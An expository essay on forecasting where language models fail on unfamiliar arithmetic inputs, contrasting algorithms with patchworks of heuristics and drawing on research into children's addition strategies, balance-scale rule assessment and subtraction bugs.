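# Predicting out-of-distribution failure when model competence is a patchwork of heuristics

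## Heuristics, algorithms and out-of-distribution failure

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next, an ability it can use to answer questions, write software and do arithmetic. People deciding whether to rely on a model usually start with its test score, which measures how many questions it got right but not how it answered them. Two models can get the same score even if one follows a general procedure and the other combines many narrow rules, each of which works for a limited range of cases. An evaluator, who tests a model before others depend on it, needs to know whether these two kinds of skill fail differently on unfamiliar problems, and whether it is possible to predict where they will fail. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compare the goal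 of predicting such failures to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the edge cases where it may fail.

Arithmetic is convenient for studying this because every sum has a known answer, schools teach a complete procedure for finding it, and an evaluator can state exactly how a hard sum differs from an easy one. The leading models can now do ordinary sums easily, and *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) counts five-digit addition without surrounding context as a simple task for them. It is less clear how models add. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes one line of research that finds structured, algorithm-like procedures and another that finds mostly pattern-matching.

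### Four ways to add 147 and 255

An algorithm is a procedure that, if carried out correctly, gives the right answer on every input of a defined kind, however large. Column addition is an example. To add 147 and 255, we start with the rightmost column, where 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1 to the next column on the left. There, 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. In the last column, 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which makes the answer 402. Adding forty-digit numbers takes the same steps, repeated over more columns.

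A memorized table stores answers, such as "147 + 255 = 402", and involves no calculation. A table for every pair of numbers from 100 to 999 needs 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries, and it does not contain the answer to 1,147 + 255. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that imitates intelligence by looking up every response in a gigantic table. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this "Blockhead" poorly describes what researchers now find inside language models, although the models do memorize some of their training text.

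A heuristic is a rule that gives or favours the right answer on a limited class of inputs, with no guarantee outside it. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) describe a heuristic for addition that computes each digit of the answer using only that digit's column and the column immediately to its right. This works for the leading digit of 147 + 293, because the tens digits add to 13, so a carry into the hundreds is certain and the leading digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the rule ignores when it computes the leading digit. A model using this rule can only guess between 3 and 4, so it answers 402 half the time and 302 the other half.

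A patchwork of heuristics is a skill produced by many overlapping heuristics whose contributions add up. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces one to individual components of several language models and calls it a "bag of heuristics". Suppose a model is adding 147 and 255. One rule favours every answer ending in 2, because the last digits are 7 and 5, and another favours every answer from 395 to 405, because the two numbers are near 150 and 250. Only 402 is favoured by both. The precision of the result depends on how finely the rules divide up the numbers. If the range ran from 390 to 410, then 392 would tie with 402.

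Each of these is a strategy for getting an answer, and one learner may use several. Children, for example, mix recall, counting and column addition. All four strategies can score the same on a test of familiar sums. The table holds every answer, the algorithm is right by construction, and the patchwork is right wherever its rules are fine-grained enough. The one-column rule also gets full marks if the test includes no sum whose tens digits add to nine. With random digits, one sum in ten has that property and the rule gets about half of those wrong, so it gets about 95% of three-digit sums right. A grader could easily attribute the other 5% to carelessness.

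*Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of neural networks that predict the output of short programs, raised this problem about its own results. Adding each column and ignoring carries gives the right answer whenever no carry arises, which is about 30% of the time for random three-digit numbers. A network could also do well by piecing together memorized two-digit sums. The paper left open how far its network was from the real algorithm, because finding out would have required test problems very different from the training problems, and both came from the same distribution.

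Li and colleagues later built that difference into an experiment. They trained 270 small models to accept or reject strings of brackets, using examples that fitted two rules equally well: a counting rule (as many closing brackets as opening ones) and a nesting rule (every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one). All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but these scores did not predict how each model would treat strings such as "))((", which satisfy the counting rule and violate the nesting rule. Sixty-six models accepted every such string, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between.

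### Kinds of shift

In-distribution inputs resemble those in a system's training or test data. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from them in a specified way. Specifying the difference matters because a strategy can keep working under one kind of change and fail under another.

| Kind of shift | Familiar input | Shifted input |
|---|---|---|
| Larger inputs | 147 + 255 | 81,147 + 40,255 |
| More operands (numbers to add) | 147 + 255 | 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 |
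| Changed symbols | 147 + 255 | ADG + BEE, where A = 1, B = 2 and so on |
| Changed wording | 147 + 255 | A library with 147 maps buys 255 more. How many has it now? |
| A combination never seen together | Adding numbers; reversing a string | Add 147 and 255, then reverse the digits |

*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) treats length generalization, the move from shorter to longer inputs, as the standard example, and uses "compositional generalization" for combining skills that a model learned separately. A careful test changes one thing at a time. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), models are trained on transformations of the letters A P P L, and the test adds one letter, drops one transformation or inserts a stray symbol. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives the reasoning behind such tests, which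 is that a model that has learned the skill, and not just the patterns of one distribution, should stay accurate when the inputs change but the required skill stays the same.

That inference needs some care when wording or symbols are involved. Column addition doesn't include a method for reading a story about maps, so a model could have a perfect adding procedure and still fail the library question because it never recognized a sum. Outsiders also can't always tell whether an input is out of distribution, since the developers of most leading models do not publish their training text.

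The variety of the training data also affects whether a model learns a rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied how consistently particular tokens (units of text) were paired with particular roles during training, then reversed the pairings in the test, so that a model relying on the tokens instead of the rule would fail. Among models trained on a vocabulary of only 100 tokens, those that had seen fully consistent pairings failed. Models with a larger vocabulary passed even after seeing such pairings.

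### Three things to forecast

A failure forecast predicts, before anyone runs the model, which inputs it will get wrong or how often it will be wrong. The forecast can be about average accuracy after a distribution shift ("70% on sums of four numbers"), a class of inputs the model will get wrong ("sums whose tens digits add to nine"), or the outcome on a single input ("it will get 147 + 255 wrong").

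Forecasts of average accuracy can be quite good. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares forecasting methods for image recognition. One method, which uses the agreement among several models, had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 on two shifted sets of images. For language models, *Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts accuracy from how consistent a model's answers are with one another. When the method was fitted on eleven models and applied to a twelfth, its predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average and 13.1 at worst. This is an easier task than forecasting accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of problem, because the method was fitted on the same datasets.

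An accurate average may still be of little use to a particular user. If a model gets 90% of sums right but fails whenever the tens digits add to nine, someone who works only with such sums will see only errors. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) found a similar limit in average scores when comparing two ways of training models on Python programming problems. When the models had to solve the same problems in a different programming language, the pass rates showed a gap but not its cause. Inspecting the failures revealed the cause. Of the programs from models trained by imitation, 17.6% did not compile, compared with 5.5% from models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

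Forecasts for single inputs usually come from an assessor, a separate predictor that estimates whether a given model will succeed on a given input. *Beyond the high score* (2025) writes it as

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r),

where π describes the system, μ is the problem and r is a possible result. When the result is simply right or wrong, the assessor estimates the probability of a right answer. The paper adds a warning: what a simple assessor learns depends on the tasks in its own training data, and different tasks would have given it different coefficients. So an assessor can have an out-of-distribution problem of its own. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) accordingly tests its assessors both on new items from familiar datasets and on a whole dataset held back from training.

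The usual measure of such predictors is AUC-ROC (also written AUROC), the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score forecasts of whether coding systems will complete particular tasks. As an example, suppose a model gets three of five sums right. The predictor had given those three sums probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 of being answered correctly, and the other two 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher probability in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

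AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, although the assessor now predicts an average of 28% correct when the true figure is 60%. A crude distinction can also produce a high value. An assessor that merely rates three-digit sums as easy and thirty-digit sums as hard may rank a mixed set very well but be unable to predict which thirty-digit sums will fail. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found much the same with programs that predict the failure of coding systems from a record of the run. After accounting for task difficulty and model identity, it found that the predictors added practically nothing to the overall AUC-ROC.

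### How a transformer produces an answer

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers. Baeumel and colleagues note that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B split 147 into three digits, while Llama-3-8B keeps it as one token. A transformer then produces its answer one token at a time, from left to right. This is awkward for addition because column addition goes from right to left. A model that writes single digits must produce the 4 of 402 before the 0 or the 2.

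For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, liken this list to a communal table on which successive panels of jurors leave notes for the next panel. Each layer contains attention heads and neurons. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for example from "255" to the equals sign where the answer must appear. Neurons become active when particular patterns are present and add further information to the list. A neuron might respond whenever both numbers are odd.

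After the last layer, the network turns the list into an output score, or logit, for every token it could produce next. A token's probability is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, so the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If 402 and 392 start with equal logits and four neurons each add 0.5 to the logit of 402, the difference becomes 2, and 402 is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as 392. A patchwork can work this way in practice, with many components each adding a little to the right answer's logit and no single neuron computing the sum. It can also fail by a small margin, when the additions to a wrong answer's logit are slightly larger in total.

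Researchers look for a circuit, the subset of a network's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. They often check a component's role by ablation, which means disabling it, by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. If accuracy collapses on even numbers but holds on odd numbers, the component was probably involved in handling even numbers. If accuracy doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another component may have compensated. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study that searched the small model GPT-2 twenty times for a circuit sufficient for one task and found several with little overlap.

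### Why the answer is not obvious

A patchwork of heuristics may be good enough to handle new inputs, so finding out whether a model has a patchwork or an algorithm may not be enough to predict failure. There are 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and a set of rules that got all of them right would be as dependable on those sums as column addition. Queloz and Beckmann warn that finding a crude rule inside a model does not show that the whole mechanism is unsound, since other rules may supply exactly what the crude one lacks.

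A model can have a sound internal structure and still behave badly. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a small transformer trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its internal activity contained an accurate street map, but when the destination was twice as far away as in training, the signal marking the taxi's position on the map became too weak, and the model made impossible turns.

A model that can represent the right rule may still not learn it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that can read all their earlier working with models that solve each subtask in isolation. Both can express the correct rule, and they perform about equally on familiar problems. But the models that can read their earlier working can also fit their training data by using text from outside the current subtask. A bias towards simple solutions leads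 them to this shortcut, which fails when that text changes.

Algorithms written by people have hidden limits too. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding half. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that a standard version, which a well-known textbook had proved correct, had an error that went unnoticed for two decades. The program found the middle by adding the two end positions and halving the total. When that total exceeded 2,147,483,647, the largest whole number the program could store, it wrapped round to a negative value and the search failed. This could happen only with lists of about a billion items or more, which were unthinkable when the textbook appeared.

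In Bloch's case, anyone who knows the size limit can calculate the failing inputs from a single line of code. But the limits of a patchwork inside a language model depend on which rules training happened to produce and how strongly each one counts, so the evaluator has to work out the model's strategy before calculating which inputs will fail.

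## How children choose among arithmetic strategies and replace them

When a young child adds two small numbers correctly, the answer does not show how the child got it. Psychologists faced this problem decades before evaluators of language models did, but they had the advantage of being able to watch the child's fingers and ask how the child had worked out the answer.

### Strategies for small sums

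Most children start with the method that teachers show them. To add 3 and 4, the child counts out three fingers, counts out four more, and then counts all seven from one. This strategy, called counting all or the sum strategy, requires saying fourteen numbers. In a shortcut version, the child counts once from one to seven while raising fingers. Counting on from the first number takes four counts ("4, 5, 6, 7"), and counting on from the larger number takes three ("5, 6, 7"). Psychologists call counting on from the larger number the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller, or minimum, number.

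Older children also use what they remember. They may recall the answer itself, such as 3 + 4 = 7 (retrieval), or recall a nearby fact, such as 3 + 3 = 6, and adjust it (decomposition). Hopkins and Russo (2017), in *Does (Problem-Based) Practice Always Make Proficient?*, recorded how 94 pupils in grades 2 to 6 at a Melbourne primary school solved 36 single-digit sums. An assistant watched each child and asked for an explanation after every answer. The pupils got 92% of the sums right, and the correct answers divided up as follows.

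| Strategy | Adding 3 and 4 | Share of correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.7% | 13.1 seconds |
| Counting on from the first number | 3, then 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2.9% | 10.8 seconds |
| Min strategy | 4, then 5, 6, 7 | 34.5% | 6.4 seconds |
| Decomposition | 3 + 3 = 6, and 1 more | 3.4% | 5.4 seconds |
| Retrieval | 7 | 55.8% | 2.3 seconds |

The counting strategies are algorithms, because careful counting gives the right answer to any sum of whole numbers, but they are too slow for large numbers. A child counting on from 81,147 at one number a second would need about eleven hours to add 40,255. Retrieval works like the memorized table described earlier, except that some entries in a child's table are wrong.

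### What the averages hid

For about fifteen years, researchers widely accepted that first and second graders solved simple sums only by the min strategy, counting on from the larger number. If they did, their solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America found this pattern in both groups and individual children.

The psychologist Robert Siegler concluded that this account was wrong. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes an experiment from the previous year that timed young children's additions and recorded how they said they solved each one. Averaged over all trials, the times again fit the min model. But the children reported five strategies in all, most children reported at least three, and they reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials. The times supported these reports. The min model explained 86% of the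 variance in solution times (how much they differed from sum to sum) on trials where a child reported the min strategy, but less than 40% on trials with any other reported strategy.

A made-up example shows how averaging can produce the line. Suppose a child always either recalls the answer in two seconds or counts from one at a second per number. If the child recalls the answer to 5 + 1 on 75% of trials, 5 + 2 on 60% and 5 + 3 on 50%, the average times are 3, 4 and 5 seconds. These averages rise by exactly one second for each extra unit in the smaller number, so the min strategy, counting on from 5, fits them perfectly even though the child never uses it.

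### The Siegler and Shrager model

If children mix strategies, a theory has to explain why a child recalls the answer to one sum and counts out another. Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed a model of this choice in 1984, and Siegler's 1988 paper sets out a more general version that runs as a computer simulation. In the model, each problem has links to several candidate answers, right and wrong, and every link has a strength. When a child tries to recall, one candidate comes to mind at random, with a probability proportional to its strength:

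Pr(answer *a*) = strength of *a* ÷ total strength of all answers to that problem.

The child then says the recalled answer aloud if its strength is above a threshold called the confidence criterion. Otherwise, the child can turn to a backup strategy, such as counting.

Siegler's example of an easy problem is 2 + 1, where the link to 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00. This distribution is "peaked" because most of the strength is on one answer. If we split the remaining 0.20 equally between 2 and 4 and set the criterion for stating an answer at 0.50, then 3 comes to mind on 80% of attempts and the child says it. On the other 20%, the child thinks of 2 or 4, but counts instead because each has a strength of only 0.10, which is below the criterion.

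A harder problem such as 3 + 5 has a "flat" distribution, with the strength spread over several answers. Suppose, again for illustration, that 8 has 0.35, 7 has 0.25, and 6 and 9 have 0.20 each. No answer reaches 0.50, so this child always counts, even though the correct answer, 8, comes to mind more often than any other.

Learning follows from a single rule. Each time the child states an answer, that answer becomes more strongly linked to the problem. Suppose each statement adds 0.05 to the strength of that link. After ten rounds of counting out 3 + 5, with nine right answers and one miscount to 7, the strength of 8 is 0.80 and the total for all answers is 1.50. Now 8 comes to mind on 53% of attempts, and the child states it without counting. A careless counter who reaches 7 on five of the ten rounds has 0.60 for 8 and 0.50 for 7. One more miscount to 7 would push it over the criterion,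 and the child would then sometimes recall a wrong answer with confidence.

Real errors reflect this history. When children can't recall a product, they usually fall back on repeated addition. For 8 × 4, they sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or make a small addition error and get 33. Siegler reports that these are also the most common kinds of error when children recall products, and that adults make them under time pressure. The rule also implies that children who carry out backup strategies more accurately stop needing them sooner, which Siegler calls ironic.

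The 1988 version adds a first step in which the child picks a strategy. Each strategy has a strength based on its past speed and accuracy, both on the particular problem and across all problems. On a new problem, the strength depends only on the overall record. If the child picks retrieval and the recalled answer falls short of the criterion, the child picks again. This step explains why kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. Each count is harder for them when they start from an arbitrary number than when they start from one. The min strategy easily makes up for this difficulty on 9 + 1, where it replaces ten counts with one, but it only halves the counting on 5 + 5.

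The model also fits the broad pattern of when children count. Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices*, a textbook chart drawn from Siegler's earlier work, shows a strong correlation between how many errors children make on a problem and how often they use a visible strategy to solve it. Four- and five-year-olds usually recalled the answer to 2 + 2 and usually counted to solve 4 + 3.

Shrager has since rebuilt the model as a small neural network. In *A Small Math Model*, Rahman and Shrager (2025) trained it to count and to add numbers from 1 to 5, and measured its confidence by how widely its output probabilities were spread across the possible answers. When confidence was too low, the network fell back on finger-counting, using counting skills it had learned, and then trained on the result. Early in training, it split its probability for 3 + 4 among 3 and 4, which are in the question;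 5, which comes next when counting "3, 4"; and near misses such as 6 and 8. By the end, almost all of the probability was on 7. The use of finger-counting rose to a peak and then fell to zero. If Rahman and Shrager introduced addition before the network could count reliably, finger-counting gave it unreliable answers to train on, and progress stalled for a while.

### Children who keep counting

The model fits one group of children less well. Under its learning rule, accurate counting should build strong links and lead to retrieval. But Hopkins and Russo cite earlier research in which about 35% of seventh graders still relied on the min strategy for simple sums and used it accurately. In their own Melbourne sample, 39 of the 94 pupils were in this group. These pupils used the min strategy on 55% of trials and retrieval on 36%.

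Hopkins and Russo suspected that a cautious child with a high confidence criterion may count even with the right answer in mind. They gave six children the same 36 sums on up to fifteen consecutive school days. Three had been classed as accurate counters, and three came from a group that already relied mainly on recall. Two of the three children in the recall group improved, by about 0.7 and 1.4 more recalled answers per session. None of the accurate counters showed a reliable gain, though one of them turned out to make frequent counting errors and did not belong in that group.

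Six children are too few to settle the question, and the experiment measured how often they recalled answers, not how confident they had to be before stating one. Hopkins and Russo also mention habit as an alternative explanation. A researcher who can choose the confidence criterion after seeing the results can make the model fit almost any mixture of counting and recall. The model constrains a forecast only if the researcher estimates a child's criterion from some sums and then predicts the child's behaviour on others.

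### Discovering the min strategy

Schools teach the sum strategy, but children seem to invent the min strategy for themselves. Siegler and Eric Jenkins tried to observe when this happens in a study published in 1989. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) summarizes their method. Every week for eleven weeks, the researchers gave each of eight children about fifteen addition problems. After each problem, they asked how the child had got the answer, said whether it was right, and awarded a gold star if it was. They filmed the sessions to identify the first trial on which a child counted on from the larger number. Seven of the eight children discovered the strategy without help from the researchers.

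The children discovered the min strategy without getting stuck, although psychologists had often supposed that people change methods when they get stuck. They first used it on problems such as 4 + 1, 5 + 2 and 1 + 24, which were not unusual for the set, and some had already solved the same problem by an older method. They took longer than normal on the discovery problem and on those just before it, but the problems were not especially error-prone. Some children knew they had found something new. Siegler notes that others said they had counted from one, even though they had audibly started at the larger number.

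Some of the problems were meant to push children toward the min strategy. Counting from one to solve 2 + 23 is slow and easy to get wrong, while the min strategy needs only "24, 25". In an early report, written while the study was still running, Siegler said that within two sessions of meeting such problems, the children's use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials where they counted. They kept using it when the researchers went back to ordinary sums like 7 + 4.

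According to the early report, these problems led children both to discover the min strategy and to use it more. According to Jones and VanLehn, the finished study supported only the second effect, because children who had already used the min strategy began to use it much more, while those who had not were no more likely to discover it. A child can therefore know a better method for weeks but use it on few of the problems where it would help, until something makes the old method laborious.

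Grupe and Bray (1997), in *Strategy Discovery in Kindergartners Solving Addition Problems*, later followed 27 children for twelve weeks. Each session had six problems with two small numbers, three with one larger number, and three with a number above ten. The children discovered the min strategy equally often on each type. Since half the problems were small ones, the discovery rate per problem was twice as high on either of the harder types. By contrast, 71% of discoveries in Siegler and Jenkins's study came on small problems, but only seven children made discoveries, so that is five children. Failure was not necessary for discovery in either study, and Grupe and Bray's children were right on at least 78% of the trials where they first used a new strategy.

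### SCADS and its rivals

The 1984 model could choose among existing strategies but could not invent new ones. In 1998, Shrager and Siegler published *SCADS* (Strategy Choice and Discovery Simulation) to add that ability. *Two Plus Three Is Five* (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014) describes its parts. The simulation starts with the sum strategy and a memory for answers like the one in the earlier model. One module proposes new strategies, for instance by cutting redundant steps such as counting the same fingers twice. Another checks each proposal and rejects those that could not give a correct sum, such as a procedure that counts one number twice and ignores the other.

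*SCADS* has the filter because children make so few conceptual mistakes. Siegler and Jenkins saw many miscounts but no sign that children tried out faulty procedures, which they would have done if they were experimenting at random. With the filter, *SCADS* finds the same strategies as children, in the same order and without trial and error. It also applies a new strategy narrowly at first and more broadly after challenging problems, as children did after 2 + 23.

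The knowledge built into the filter is harder to justify. *SCADS* gives it a "goal sketch", which *The application and development of an addition goal sketch* describes as a basic understanding of the goals and causal relations of addition. This understanding is assumed to grow as a child practises counting out sums. Hansen and colleagues object that the simulation never models that growth, so it begins with much of the knowledge that a theory of learning ought to explain. They add that the simulation changes strategies far faster than the children did.

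Their alternative learns by reward, without a filter, and is biased towards routines that children already know, such as reciting the numbers in order. A child who has counted out the first number may simply carry on counting, and this slip is the shortcut version of the sum strategy. The simulation got 13.4% of its answers wrong, compared with 15% for the children, and rarely made the conceptual errors that the filter was supposed to prevent. But it handled only sums up to 5, and it could not be tested precisely against the children's behaviour because the detailed raw data were not available.

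In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica also leave out the filter, noting that children often have little insight into the strategies they use. Their simulated learner prefers simple procedures that are fast and accurate. With this preference alone, the learner did not reproduce children's progression, because it began by counting on from the first number and never used the sum strategy. When they added an opening phase of imitating a teacher, the learner moved from the sum strategy to the shortcut, then to counting on from the first number, and finally to the min strategy. Including counting on from the first number is a weakness, because Hansen and colleagues note that children rarely do it.

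All three simulations end up at the min strategy, so the sequence of strategies alone can't show which mechanism children use. Odd behaviours that only one simulation predicts are more useful tests. For example, Hansen and colleagues predict that children who are just starting to use the shortcut will sometimes count past the right answer, and Siegler and Jenkins reported occasional errors of that kind.

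### Overlapping waves

Siegler calls the overall pattern "overlapping waves". In this account, a child has several strategies at any time, and development changes how often the child uses each one. Counting all becomes rarer, the min strategy spreads and later declines, and retrieval slowly takes over. Older theories described development as a staircase, with each age group using one typical method before moving to the next. Bower reports in *Learning in Waves* (2001) that children often go back to older methods for a while after finding better ones.

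*Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012), the largest direct test among these studies, followed 98 children who were learning single-digit multiplication and assessed them once a week, eight times. ("Microgenetic" studies observe learners often enough to see a change as it happens.) It used latent growth modelling, which estimates a starting point and a rate of change for each child, and confirmed the overlapping waves. Strategy and accuracy were closely related both at the start and in how they changed. Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, predicted both.

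The per-child estimates matter because a group average can look like a wave even when no child behaves that way. If eight children each switched abruptly from the sum strategy to the min strategy in a different week, the average would still change gradually, so a smooth group curve is weak evidence by itself. Siegler's own objection to averaging therefore applies to his theory too. The trial-by-trial records largely address this objection, since they show that individual children did mix three or more strategies.

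Researchers' categories may also not match the strategies children use. Researchers assign each trial to one of a few categories based on what they see and what the child says, and some children misdescribed what they had just done. Hansen and colleagues suggest that children may put a method together from smaller pieces as they go. Their simulation often recalled the larger number without counting it out, then followed the rest of the sum strategy. Nobody had reported this in children, but an observer using the standard categories could have recorded it as the sum strategy. Bower raises the broader concern that frequent sessions with a researcher may not show how children learn elsewhere.

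### What the model implies for forecasts

The Siegler and Shrager model makes the chance of an error depend on the problem, the child's history with it and the child's confidence criterion. Two children who both have the illustrative strengths for 3 + 5, and who both miscount one time in ten, can have different error rates because their criteria differ. A cautious child with a criterion of 0.50 always counts and gets 10% wrong. A child with a criterion of 0.22 states 8 on 35% of trials, states 7 on 25% and counts on the remaining 40%, and so gets 29% wrong, 25% from false recall and 4% from miscounting. If both children had to answer instantly and could not count, each would be wrong 65% of the time.

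Even a forecaster who knew all these quantities could give only a probability for a single answer, because recall is partly random. According to Hansen and colleagues, the criterion in the 1984 version also varies from one attempt to the next.

The backup strategy also helps on unfamiliar problems. A child who has never practised a sum has no strong link to any answer, but a child who notices this can count instead, which often gives a slow right answer rather than a fast wrong one. A patchwork of heuristics that only adds up its rules' contributions has no such fallback, so it produces an answer even when it barely favours that answer over the others. Evidence from language models themselves is needed to determine whether they have a comparable backup strategy.

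Counting can also go wrong, and how often depends on how the child counts. Suppose a child makes a mistake on 2% of counting steps. With the min strategy, the child solves 2 + 23 by counting two steps up from 23, and gets it wrong about 4% of the time. Counting from one to 25 goes wrong about 40% of the time. The sum and the error rate per step are the same in both cases, so predicting how often the child will get the sum wrong requires knowing which strategy the child will use.

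## Diagnosing a child's strategy and predicting the next error

A psychologist can infer how a child solved a sum from what the child visibly did, what the child said afterwards and how long the answer took. Each kind of evidence can mislead. Average solution times, for example, wrongly suggested that young children always used the min strategy.

*Standardized assessment of strategy use and working memory in early mental arithmetic* (Wu, Meyer and colleagues, 2008) compared the three methods on simple addition in 59 second and third graders, 20 of them low achievers. The children's reports agreed almost perfectly with the observers' records, with a kappa of 0.948. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If two records would match on half of the trials by chance, a kappa of 0.948 means they matched on about 97%.

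A child's self-report and an observer's record can agree and both be wrong. If a child counts silently but reports recall, an observer who sees no counting will probably record recall too. A long pause would reveal the counting, since recall usually takes much less time. Wu and colleagues found that an analysis of response times was more sensitive than observation or self-report to group differences in how children choose strategies.

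Researchers also need a rule for conflicting evidence. *Unpacking associations among children's spatial skills, mathematics, and arithmetic strategies* coded strategies from both children's visible behaviour and their own reports, and gave priority to the behaviour. If a child counted on fingers but claimed to have known the answer, the researchers recorded counting.

All of this describes a sum the child has already solved. We can predict the child's answer to the next sum only if the child uses the same strategy again and we have problems that reveal which strategy it is.

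### Rules on the balance scale

Siegler developed a way of choosing such problems with a balance scale. *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)* describes a beam that rests on a central support and has evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The researcher puts weights on the pegs, and the child predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights by their distance from the centre on each side and compare the results.

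*The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children's Rule Learning* describes four rules that children might follow. Under Rule I, the child compares only the weights. Under Rule II, the child also compares the distances, but only if the weights are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both, but has no method for cases where one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Rule IV is the correct method.

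Rule assessment means choosing problems on which the candidate rules give different answers, then identifying which rule a child uses from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The bracket experiment described earlier used the same method, with strings on which the counting rule and the nesting rule give different answers. In the table below, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg from the centre. A child using Rule III guesses whenever weight and distance conflict.

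| Problem | Left | Right | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 at 2 | 2 at 2 | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Distance | 3 at 3 | 3 at 2 | Balance | Left | Left | Left |
| Conflict, weight wins | 4 at 2 | 2 at 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left |
| Conflict, distance wins | 3 at 2 | 2 at 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right |
| Conflict, balance | 3 at 2 | 2 at 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Balance |
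| Expected score on random problems | | | 64% | 83% | 81% | 100% |

The bottom row covers all 256 problems that have one to four weights on one of four pegs on each side. On a random selection of these, Rules II and III get almost the same score, with the more advanced Rule III doing slightly worse. Conflict problems separate the two rules easily, because a child using Rule II gets every "weight wins" problem right and every "distance wins" problem wrong, while a child using Rule III guesses and gets about a third of each right. A child who advances from Rule II to Rule III will therefore get worse at "weight wins" problems, a drop that a total score would not reveal.

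The method can only find rules that the researcher has thought of. A child who adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them would get all five problems in the table right and look like a user of Rule IV. To distinguish the two rules, the researcher needs a problem such as four weights on the first peg against two on the third, where the sums are 5 and 5 but the products are 4 and 6.

Some children seem to add weight and distance. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* used a statistical model to sort children by their patterns of answers. At the first test, about 21% fitted the addition strategy and 43% fitted one of two simpler strategies. The other 36% fell into groups that matched none of the expected strategies. Some children may not follow a rule. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* compares rule-based accounts with the theory that children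 integrate information about weight and distance. If that theory is right about a particular child, assigning the child to the nearest rule will give a clear diagnosis but some wrong predictions.

### Bugs in subtraction

A wrong answer on the balance scale can take only two forms, but a wrong answer to a written subtraction has several digits, so it reveals much more about the child's method. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton borrowed the programmer's word "bug" for a small, consistent departure from the correct procedure, such as a missing step. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, require a diagnosis of a bug to predict which problems the child will get wrong and every digit of the wrong answers. They distinguish bugs from slips, which are unintended errors that even experts make, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5.

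*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) uses the subtractions 305 − 117 and 315 − 117 to illustrate a bug called Borrow-Across-Zero. In the first, we can't take 7 from 5, so we need to borrow from the tens column. That column contains 0, so we go on to the hundreds and change the 3 to 2, the 0 to 9 and the 5 to 15. The columns then give 15 − 7 = 8, 9 − 1 = 8 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer is 188.

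A child with the bug doesn't change the 0 to 9. The units column still gives 8, but the tens column is now 0 − 1, so the child borrows from the hundreds a second time and changes the 2 to 1. The columns give 8, 9 and 0, and the child writes 98. In 315 − 117, the tens digit is 1, so the child doesn't have to borrow across a zero and correctly answers 198.

Burton's program Debuggy looks for a set of bugs that reproduces a child's answers to a whole test. Researchers ran it on the work of thousands of students and found 76 subtraction bugs. VanLehn (1985), in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, cites similar studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers. VanLehn stresses that a bug is a notation for a child's errors and does not explain them.

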